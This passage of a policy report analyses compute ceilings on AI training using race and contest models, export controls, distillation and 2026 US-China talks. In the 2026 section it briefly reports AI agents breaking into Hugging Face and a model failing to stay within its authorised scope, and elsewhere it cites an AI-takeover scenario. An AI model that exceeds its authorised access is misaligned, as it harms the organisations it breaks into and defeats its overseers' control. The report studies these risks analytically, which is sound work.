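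A government could slow entry by charging a fee for each run at the ceiling and raising the fee as chips got cheaper. In the example, a fee of $2.25 billion on top of $2.25 billion of compute would reduce the number of developers from seven back to three. But the fee would favour the richest companies, much as David Sacks says compliance costs do, and it would have no effect on developers in countries that didn't charge it.

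## Whether closer competition reduces safety investment

A ceiling that lets more developers catch up with the leader may also leave the leader less time for safety work. A developer whose nearest rival is six months behind can spend three months testing a model and still release it first. If a ceiling brings that rival level, the developer could lose the race by spending the same three months on testing.

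The opposite argument is that a ceiling frees money for safety. In the example with prizes of $40 billion and $20 billion, the leader spends an average of $10 billion on compute without a limit and $1 billion under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. More training compute can no longer win it the race, so it could put the other $9 billion into safety. A model trained at a lower frontier can probably also do less damage, whatever the developer's margin.

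The first argument is mainly about time, and the second is mainly about money and chips. A limit on training compute frees money and chips for safety work, but it doesn't delay a rival's release. So its effect on safety depends on whether safety work mostly requires time or money and chips, and on how much a developer gains by skipping it.

### When skipping safety wins the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that supports the first argument. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0 for a team that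 doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows the teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only with safety below s − Δ, so the runner-up values winning at slightly less than s − Δ. It values letting the leader win at s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses safety of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is above 1.

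The leader's safety is therefore proportional to its lead. At the highest enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance, and with no lead, disaster is certain. Halving the enmity doubles the safety a given lead allows, but doesn't help teams that are exactly level. In this model, a ceiling that removed all differences in capability would therefore guarantee disaster.

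Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. A small µ means teams differ little in capability compared with what they can gain by skipping safety. The table shows results from their formulas at the highest enmity.

| µ | Two teams, no capabilities known | Two teams, each knows only its own | Two teams, all capabilities known | Five teams, all capabilities known |
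|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% | 45% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and µ is large. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

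In the table, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But at lower enmity, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42% when all capabilities are public and 56% when they are private. This matters for enforcement because publishing inspection results under a compute ceiling would show each developer how much compute its rivals had used.

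### The assumptions behind the collapse

In their preliminary draft *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) criticise two of the model's assumptions as extreme. One is that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. When luck also affects the outcome, cutting corners on safety improves a team's chance of winning by less, and they find that most races become safer. Public knowledge of capabilities then often lowers the risk too, because teams that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

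The first column of the table shows a similar result for the original model. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities are equals when they choose their safety levels. With two teams and µ = 1, each still chooses a safety level of 0.5, because it can't be sure that slightly less safety would win. A compute ceiling likewise leaves developers unsure whose research will turn out best. Since small differences in compute rarely decide who leads in AI, equal compute would probably lower safety somewhat, but not to zero.

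Emery and colleagues also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the risk is higher, because laggards cut more corners and each team relies partly on the others' caution. This would matter more under a compute ceiling, because several losing developers might then have models nearly as capable as the winner's.

The size of the gap may have a different effect when a race unfolds over time. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, as described by Emery and colleagues, a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. A hostile laggard that is far behind presumably has the most to gain from taking risks.

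*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) identifies another assumption, that a disaster harms all firms equally. Suppose the firm responsible also loses an amount equal to the value of winning, perhaps through legal liability. The reasoning used for the runner-up then implies that two evenly matched teams at the highest enmity would choose a safety level of 0.5 instead of 0. A government could therefore use liability to offset some of the danger of a close race without giving any firm a lead, although liability would do little if a disaster destroyed the courts or the company.

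The most important assumption for a ceiling is that skipping safety always raises a team's score. Whether it holds depends on what the law limits. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is at its highest, so the risk without a limit is 70%. A ceiling raises the risk to 100% if it removes the leader's capability advantage but still lets both teams gain by skipping safety.

Suppose instead that the law limits the score itself, at a level that the laggard can reach with safety of 0.5 and the leader with 0.8. Neither can gain by cutting safety further, because a higher score is illegal. If a coin toss breaks ties, each wins half the time and the risk falls to 35%. Both laws make the contest more even, but they have opposite effects on safety. These figures are calculations from Armstrong and colleagues' model, not results they published.

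A training-compute ceiling falls between these two laws. A developer at the ceiling can't enlarge its training run by skipping safety work, but it can still release its model earlier by skipping tests. A ceiling would therefore be safer with a minimum testing period for every developer, since no one could then gain time by testing less.

### Safety work that needs compute

Some safety work needs compute of its own. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who divide the compute they buy between performance and safety. If a developer uses X_p for performance and X_s for safety, its performance p and its odds s of not causing a disaster are

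p = B·X_p^β and s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The number θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance, as in the lottery.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive compute raises safety only if safety gets harder quickly enough as performance rises (θ > α/β). A higher price makes developers buy less compute for both performance and safety. Lower performance makes safety easier to achieve, but this outweighs the loss of safety compute only under that condition. Jensen and colleagues checked this result numerically in many cases but did not prove it. Their model also fixes the number of developers, so it doesn't account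 for any that a higher price would drive out of the race.

Unlike a price, a ceiling can restrict compute for performance and leave compute for safety alone. Suppose α, β and θ are all 0.5, and a developer has an 80% chance of not causing a disaster. If a ceiling cuts its performance compute to a quarter and its safety compute stays the same, that chance rises to 85%. If the ceiling also cuts its safety compute to a quarter, the chance falls to 74%. Developers might then change how they divide their compute in either case, but the equations give a general result for identical developers. A ceiling that exempts safety compute makes them safer whenever θ is above zero, while one that puts both uses under a single allowance makes them safer only if θ > α/β, the same condition as for a price.

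Existing rules for counting training compute would include some safety work but not all of it. The European and Californian rules include fine-tuning, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts just as training it to write better code does. Testing a finished model or studying how it works internally involves no further training and probably wouldn't count. If a ceiling used the same counting rule, a developer that had reached it would have to give up some capability training to do more safety training, but it could do as much testing as it could pay for.

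Exempting safety training would remove this conflict but would encourage developers to label other training as safety work. The same training often makes a model both safer and more useful. A separate safety allowance equal to 10% of the ceiling would limit the effect of mislabeling. In the lottery, a developer that used its whole allowance for other training would raise its chance of beating an otherwise equal rival only from 50% to 52%.

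Jensen and colleagues also give some support to the argument that a lead promotes safety. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that its rivals can't seriously compete, it can be careful and still win, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. But a small subsidy to one developer can make the race less safe.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on whether it goes to the more or the less productive developer. When higher performance makes safety much harder to achieve, helping the more productive developer is usually better, because a closer race would push both to invest less in safety. When higher performance makes safety only slightly harder, or easier, and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the less productive one can be better. A compute limit that narrows the gap between developers is therefore more worrying if safe models are hard to make competitive than if customers demand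 safety anyway.

### More firms and the causes of haste

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the firms together put more of it into speed and less into safety, which raises the chance that AGI, once it arrives, is catastrophic. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that stayed out, so the firm may as well try to win.

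Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because each firm can invest more in both speed and safety, but above the critical number of firms it increases the risk. So restricting all of a firm's resources could make catastrophe more likely when there are few firms. A ceiling that doesn't restrict safety resources should be less likely to have this effect. But if cheaper chips later allow more developers to reach the ceiling, the number of firms may exceed the critical number.

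Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the reasons firms go too fast. The model has three equal labs, and each divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research adds knowledge every month. At the assumed rate, a year of safety research cuts the danger at any later level of capability by about 64%. A lab that advances more slowly therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level.

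In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule giving every lab the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

Under the common rule, one more month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by 0.0025, which is enough to make up for waiting. A racing lab needs a reduction of about 0.083. Of that, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 0.075 because delay makes the lab less likely to win the prize.

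The contest for the prize accounts for most of this difference, but its share of the extra catastrophe risk depends on the order in which the labs' incentives are corrected. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after each lab already counts all the danger from its own research closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the three figures are 69%, 20% and 44%. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed, including the prize.

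These shares are assumptions, not measurements. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The results are more useful for showing that two causes reinforce each other than for ranking them.

Gan doesn't compare close races with uneven ones, but the model's formula for the chance of winning allows a rough comparison. When two labs are level, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by 1.9 percentage points. The gain falls to 1.4 points when the labs' chances are 75% and 25%, and to 0.7 when they are 90% and 10%. A ceiling that turned a 75–25 race into an even one would raise the gain from arriving earlier by a third. That is a real drawback, but it is far smaller than the collapse in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

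Requiring more safety research reduces the risk less than slowing every lab down. If every lab has to put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the racing labs move even more of their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on research, with the same safety share, lowers it to 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

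A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would. If one of the three labs adopts the research share that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the rule's benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about slowing down alone and expect a credible commitment to make rivals slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

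### Stopping together

In the models so far, developers choose once, without responding to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can stop at any time. Each firm's technology advances steadily until the firm stops, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Advancing the frontier may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk depends only on how far the more advanced firm has gone. Once both stop, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

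Early on, further progress raises a firm's profits enough to justify the danger, so it continues whatever its rival does. Later the danger outweighs the gain, and each firm would rather stop if the other does too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes the point where a firm tied with a stopped rival would also stop. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

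Firms in a close race still stop later, at a higher disaster rate, even when their only safety decision is when to stop. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if each period is a year, two evenly matched firms keep advancing until the disaster rate reaches 0.8 a year. By the same formula, a firm two years ahead of a rival that has stopped would stop at about 0.42.

Slow detection can break this cooperation. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains. If the news takes too long on average to reach the rival, racing until disaster becomes one possible equilibrium. In a second example, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years, so slow detection would rarely be enough to cause that outcome there.

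Distrust is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a firm suspects that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. In the second example, with an average delay of two years, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race until disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race until disaster.
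- Above 17%, endless racing between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust grows.

The required trust is this low because racing is extremely dangerous in the example. A disaster rate of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster in a year of further racing. At a rate of 0.6 a year, each firm's trust would need to be above 38% to rule out an equilibrium in which neither ever stops.

Faster detection doesn't always help. It makes a firm more willing to stop first, but it also reduces what the firm loses by continuing until the rival has visibly stopped. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in detection can therefore break an agreement to stop together, and a larger one can restore it.

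An enforced ceiling would let firms stop without trusting each other, as long as they trusted the inspectors. It could also make them stop earlier. In the second example, a firm's own progress makes its profits grow at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, while its rival's progress shrinks them at a rate of 0.25. If the disaster rate rises with the technology, firms that can observe each other perfectly stop when it reaches 0.5 a year. But when both advance, each firm's profits grow at a rate of only 0.25, so both would be better off under a ceiling that stopped them when the disaster rate reached 0.25. A ceiling set at a disaster rate above 0.5 would have no effect unless distrust or slow detection would otherwise lead firms to continue beyond 0.5.

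These results assume that a firm that stops stays at the same level of technology. A fixed FLOP ceiling doesn't ensure this, because better methods keep increasing what developers can do under it. The race might therefore become more dangerous each year even if every developer obeys the ceiling.

### What companies did in 2026

Two AI executives have described their position much as Fudenberg and Koh do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach.

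A month later, Anthropic made its own restraint depend on its lead over competitors. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version drops this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is direct evidence for the first argument, because a ceiling that removed Anthropic's lead would also remove the condition under which it might pause. However, the evidence concerns only stated policy, and a company under pressure to keep up has reason to blame its rivals.

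Several companies then paused some training anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement-learning training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI announced the pause in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

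In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. According to Reuters, it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic delayed training by six weeks in November.

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a narrow lead doesn't always prevent a company from pausing. But OpenAI's pauses followed visible failures by its own systems, and the known pauses at both companies lasted weeks and often covered only part of their work. A company may stop after an incident like the one at Hugging Face and still skip precautions against dangers it hasn't yet seen, and the models are mostly about less visible decisions like whether to take such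 precautions.

No compute ceiling was in force, so none of these cases shows what developers do when they all train at the same limit. They also don't show whether the companies would have been more careful with larger leads. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the same company's safety spending and testing time under large and small leads, and separate the effect of the lead from that of recent incidents.

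## National caps when firms and states compete at once

A government can limit only the developers under its control. If the United States capped training compute, the cap would apply equally to all American companies, but Chinese companies could still train at any scale they can afford. A national cap is therefore a common limit in the race among a country's own firms and a one-sided limit in the race between countries.

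### Rivalry within a country

In a nested contest, groups compete for a prize, and the members of the winning group then compete over who gets it. The economist Karl Wärneryd showed in 1998 that nesting can reduce the resources a conflict wastes. Members know they will have to fight each other for the prize if their group wins, so winning is worth less to them and they put less effort into the contest between groups.

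This makes a divided side weak against a united one. Suppose two American firms compete with one Chinese firm for a prize of $40 billion, and both stages work like a lottery. If the American side won, its two firms would each spend $10 billion fighting over the prize and keep $10 billion on average. The Chinese firm would keep the full $40 billion if it won. Under the lottery formulas, the American side therefore wins only 20% of the time. In the all-pay version, which Kai Konrad analysed in 2004, two equal American firms would spend the whole prize fighting each other, so neither would spend anything to win it for their country.

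AI companies compete with domestic and foreign rivals at once, since the same training run can put a company ahead of both. Domestic rivalry can then strengthen a country instead of weakening it. Suppose the prize is worth $40 billion to the American leader, $36 billion to a second American firm and $20 billion to a Chinese developer. In the all-pay contest, only the two American firms spend anything, so the United States always wins, whereas it would win 75% of the time with the leader alone. In the lottery, adding the second firm raises the American chance of winning from 67% to 97%.

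### A cap on one side only

Suppose each country has one developer. The American developer is the leader, with a prize of $40 billion, and the Chinese developer is the laggard, with a prize of $20 billion. The United States caps its developer's spending at $9 billion, and China sets no limit. The laggard can win for certain by spending just over $9 billion, so it expects a profit of $11 billion and the leader expects none.

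Under the method for unequal limits, the laggard spends just over $9 billion 77.5% of the time and less otherwise. The leader stays out 55% of the time and otherwise spends anything up to $9 billion. The table compares this with other ways of applying the same cap, in billions of dollars. The figures for one-sided caps are this report's own calculations from published theorems.

| Who faces the $9 billion cap | Leader's average spending | Laggard's average spending | Total | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Laggard's expected profit |
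|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 5 | 15 | 75% | 20 | 0 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 18 | 50% | 11 | 1 |
| Leader only | 2 | 8 | 10 | 5% | 0 | 11 |
| Laggard only | 7 | 1 | 8 | 95% | 31 | 0 |

Capping only the leader lowers total spending by a third but makes the laggard almost certain to win. Capping only the laggard lowers total spending even further and makes the leader nearly certain to win. Capping both raises total spending by a fifth.

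A loose cap on the leader alone can also raise total spending. By the same formulas, this happens at any cap between about $12.9 billion and $20 billion. At $19 billion, the two developers together spend $23.5 billion on average, because the laggard can now outspend the leader but must spend a lot to do so.

These swings are large because the slightest advantage decides an all-pay contest. In the lottery, a $9 billion cap has no effect, and a $6 billion cap restrains only the leader even if it covers both developers, so a cap's scope matters only at lower levels. The next table shows the lottery results, in billions of dollars, for a $1 billion cap, which is roughly the cost of 10^27 FLOP at the 2025 price.

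| Who faces the $1 billion cap | Leader's spending | Laggard's spending | Leader's chance of winning | Leader's expected profit | Laggard's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.9 | 4.4 | 67% | 17.8 | 2.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 50% | 19 | 9 |
| Leader only | 1 | 3.5 | 22% | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Laggard only | 5.3 | 1 | 84% | 28.4 | 2.2 |

Even this strict one-sided cap leaves the leader some chance of winning. The laggard also spends less than it would without a cap, because it takes less to beat a weak opponent.

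Having several firms also gives the capped country some protection. In the lottery, with the second American firm from the earlier example, the United States still has a 77% chance of winning under a $6 billion cap on both American firms, and a 32% chance under a $1 billion cap. The all-pay contest doesn't offer this protection, since under a $9 billion cap it has an equilibrium in which the second American firm stays out and the United States wins only 5% of the time.

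The number of Chinese firms also matters. In the all-pay contest, a single Chinese firm that is behind has little reason to go far beyond the American cap, so the cap indirectly restrains it. But two closely matched Chinese firms could keep outspending each other well past the cap.

### What the follower learns from the leader

The analysis so far has assumed that each developer's progress depends only on its own effort, but a follower can also copy. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, describes how distillation from American models lets Chinese developers improve faster than they could alone. It also saves their scarce compute, because American data centres generate the answers they train on. Once one Chinese developer has improved its models this way, others can distil from them.

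In September 2026, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

In their August 2026 proposals for the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil from and worse methods and models to steal. They put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. These estimates imply that China would advance at a third to two-thirds of the recent American pace without new American work to learn from.

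To include copying in the contest model, suppose the laggard gets half of the leader's progress for free and can therefore match the leader by spending half as much. As in the earlier example of a laggard with better methods, the two are then evenly matched without a cap, and the laggard spends $10 billion on average. A $9 billion cap on the leader alone cuts the laggard's average spending to about $4 billion. Without copying, the same cap raised it from $5 billion to $8 billion.

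Lifland and colleagues are therefore right that a domestic limit can slow both countries, and copying makes it more effective at doing so. But the limit is still not safe for the country that adopts it. In this example, the leader's chance of winning falls from 50% to 2.5%, though it would fall less if luck mattered more.

Lifland and colleagues answer that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. They add that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state. If the companies race ahead, China might steal their most dangerous models soon after they are built. Companies that slowed down and improved their security might end up with a larger lead. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a domestic regime could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United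 States ahead.

This argument weakens if Chinese progress depends less on copying. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned against assuming that China's advances rest solely on theft, and considered several other factors, including innovation, at least as important as distillation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Chinese researchers incredibly inventive even with far less computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how scarce chips and capital have led Chinese companies to focus on efficiency. Developers used to working with little compute may also need less help from abroad.

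Assessments of the current gap between American and Chinese models differ widely. CEPA's *America’s AI advantage depends on competition and compute* describes the two countries' models as approaching parity, with compute now the deciding factor. The essay *America First* maintains that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. Part of the disagreement may come from what people measure, since a Chinese model can match American ones on established tests while its developer is still months behind on newer abilities.

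The estimate of four to eight months is consistent with Scher and colleagues' estimate that China would need six months to catch up after an American pause. It is shorter than Lifland and colleagues' one-year estimate for a complete halt. On any of these estimates, the United States could keep its lead through pauses like those of 2026, which lasted weeks, but not through a strict national cap that lasted for years while China continued.

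### Export controls as a cap on the rival

A government's export controls limit developers in the other country rather than its own. In the contest, they work like a cap on the laggard alone. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and favours strict controls, argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that a lack of compute holds them back.

The American limit has changed repeatedly. According to Lau and colleagues, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments. In November the department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

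If the approved chips performed like H100s at Grok 4's rate, 880,000 of them could complete almost five simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP in four months. A single run of 9×10^27 FLOP would need 1.6 million chips to finish in that time, so 880,000 would be too few. Export licences can therefore determine whether China could exceed an American cap.

A domestic cap barely reduces the leader's chance of winning as long as it is above what the rival can spend. In the all-pay example, if chip shortages hold the laggard to $4 billion of compute, the leader wins 99% of the time with or without a $9 billion cap on its own spending. If the leader's government lowers that cap to $3 billion, the laggard can outbid the leader, whose chance of winning falls below 1%. In the lottery, the same change lowers the leader's chance from 68% to 43%.

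This helps to explain why Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for both slower AI development and continued chip restrictions on China. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of IFP also want to extend the American lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, presents a longer lead as a way to gain time for managing risks and leverage in international negotiations.

A government has less reason to accept a common ceiling if its rival is already restricted. In the lottery with no limits, the leader expects a payoff of $17.8 billion, and a common $1 billion ceiling would raise that to $19 billion. If export controls already hold the laggard to $1 billion of compute, the leader expects $28.4 billion and would lose more than $9 billion by agreeing to the ceiling. With looser controls that hold the laggard to $4 billion, the leader expects only $18.7 billion and would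 still gain slightly from the ceiling.

The laggard gains almost $7 billion from the common ceiling in all of these cases, so export controls mainly make the leader less willing to agree in this calculation. Actual export controls have also made China suspicious. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that when American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss AI dangers, the Chinese delegation quickly turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was the US national security adviser at the time, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal for limits as a trap.

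The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to compute. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that America's aggressive approach is undermining progress towards a global safety framework.

One possible answer to Lee's question is an offer to relax controls in exchange for a verified ceiling. If the ceiling were at or below what the laggard could already train, extra chips would not help it win while both sides complied. However, it could use them for experiments, military work or serving customers, and it would have more compute available if the agreement collapsed. Keeping the controls also gives China a reason to make its own chips. If China succeeded, inspectors would lose much of the advantage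 of tracking chips from a few known factories.

### When two states would accept a common ceiling

With a $1 billion cap, the payoffs in the lottery contest form a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better without a cap whatever the other does, although the laggard does only slightly better if the leader has no cap. But both do better if both accept a cap than if neither does. In the all-pay contest, a leader this far ahead gains nothing from even the strictest common cap.

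*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived danger of going faster, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived danger is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. A ceiling therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger as well as on the state of the race.

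The model leaves out firms and assumes that governments control the pace. This assumption doesn't fit well when a government wants to move faster than its own leading companies do. In September 2026, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins" when Amodei asked for restraint.

A country could adopt a cap that lapsed if its rival exceeded it. In the lottery, the laggard would expect $9 billion if both complied with a $1 billion cap, $12.1 billion if it exceeded the cap and the leader did not respond, and $2.2 billion if its violation ended the arrangement. It would comply if it expected the leader to notice and respond before the race was over.

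In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a different bargain, in which the laggard stops pursuing a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Their model follows two countries over many periods. Research brings benefits along the way, and the first country to reach transformative AI gains a large advantage, but some discoveries harm both countries when first used.

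When the benefits of ordinary AI advances are low, the leader can persuade a laggard that is far enough behind not to compete. When those benefits and the stakes of winning are both high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for technological leadership are large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Presumably, a laggard that is almost level has too good a chance of winning to give up, while a distant one can't threaten the leader enough to get anything.

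Payments can't always replace shared technology. A laggard that received a lump sum could take the money and keep racing. Under regular payments, the leader could stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard would foresee this. Shared discoveries keep the laggard strong enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the bargain. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. They count about 40 countries able to develop nuclear weapons and only nine that have done so, though they acknowledge that alliances also helped limit the number.

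Export controls and distillation weaken this kind of bargain in AI. Controls withhold technology that the leader could trade for restraint, and distillation gives the laggard some of that technology without requiring restraint. Nobody has converted the model's units of knowledge into months, so it is unknown whether the present gap is in the favourable range. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. That suggests the gap is on the small side, at least from China's point of view.

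The bargain can work with imperfect monitoring in Stafford and Trager's model, but a leader may still refuse to let inspectors in. An article in War on the Rocks considers a pact under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a given size and allow monitoring of them. The pact would set a shared reporting threshold without limiting the size of runs. Both sides could want the warning it provides if neither expects a small lead to last. But a leader that expects its lead to become permanent has no reason to give its rival that warning.

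Inspectors checking whether a run stayed below a limit could also learn how quickly a country can assemble compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even summary reports might reveal how often a company runs experiments, and better AI could later extract more from the same records. The article therefore proposes monitoring that would prove compliance without exposing other secrets, but says such a system has not been proven able to withstand a hostile state. These secrets are valuable in the all-pay contest because rivals can easily outbid a developer whose effort they can predict.

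If states overcame these problems, a ceiling between them could last much longer than a domestic slowdown. Lifland and colleagues think an international agreement could gain years or possibly decades. But it might also leave large stocks of chips that developers could quickly turn to training if the agreement ended, a danger their AI 2040 plan addresses with "mutually assured compute destruction". A ceiling on training runs alone would not remove this danger, and the country with more chips would be ahead as soon as the agreement collapsed.

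### American and Chinese positions in 2026

Agreements between the United States and China have not covered compute so far. In Peru in November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. American interest in further talks revived in spring 2026 after Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

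The two governments could use such a channel to warn each other when an AI agent from one country has broken into the other's computer systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. McGuire thinks the relationship may not support much more than the September results.

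Trump told a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" to control or stifle AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). This appears to rule out a common ceiling under his administration, although he also said that AI needed careful management. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to a Chinese state report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi's position leaves more room for cooperation, but it doesn't include a limit on training either.

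According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This agreement, the meeting's clearest result, restricts how a country uses a model, so each could accept it without weakening its position in the race to train a better one.

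Chips remained a source of conflict. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. China's official account didn't mention chip controls, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. By the start of December, House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would indefinitely bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or renting time on them.

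The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, with their trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. A permanent ban would make it harder for American negotiators to trade easier chip access for a ceiling on training compute, because Congress would first have to change the law.
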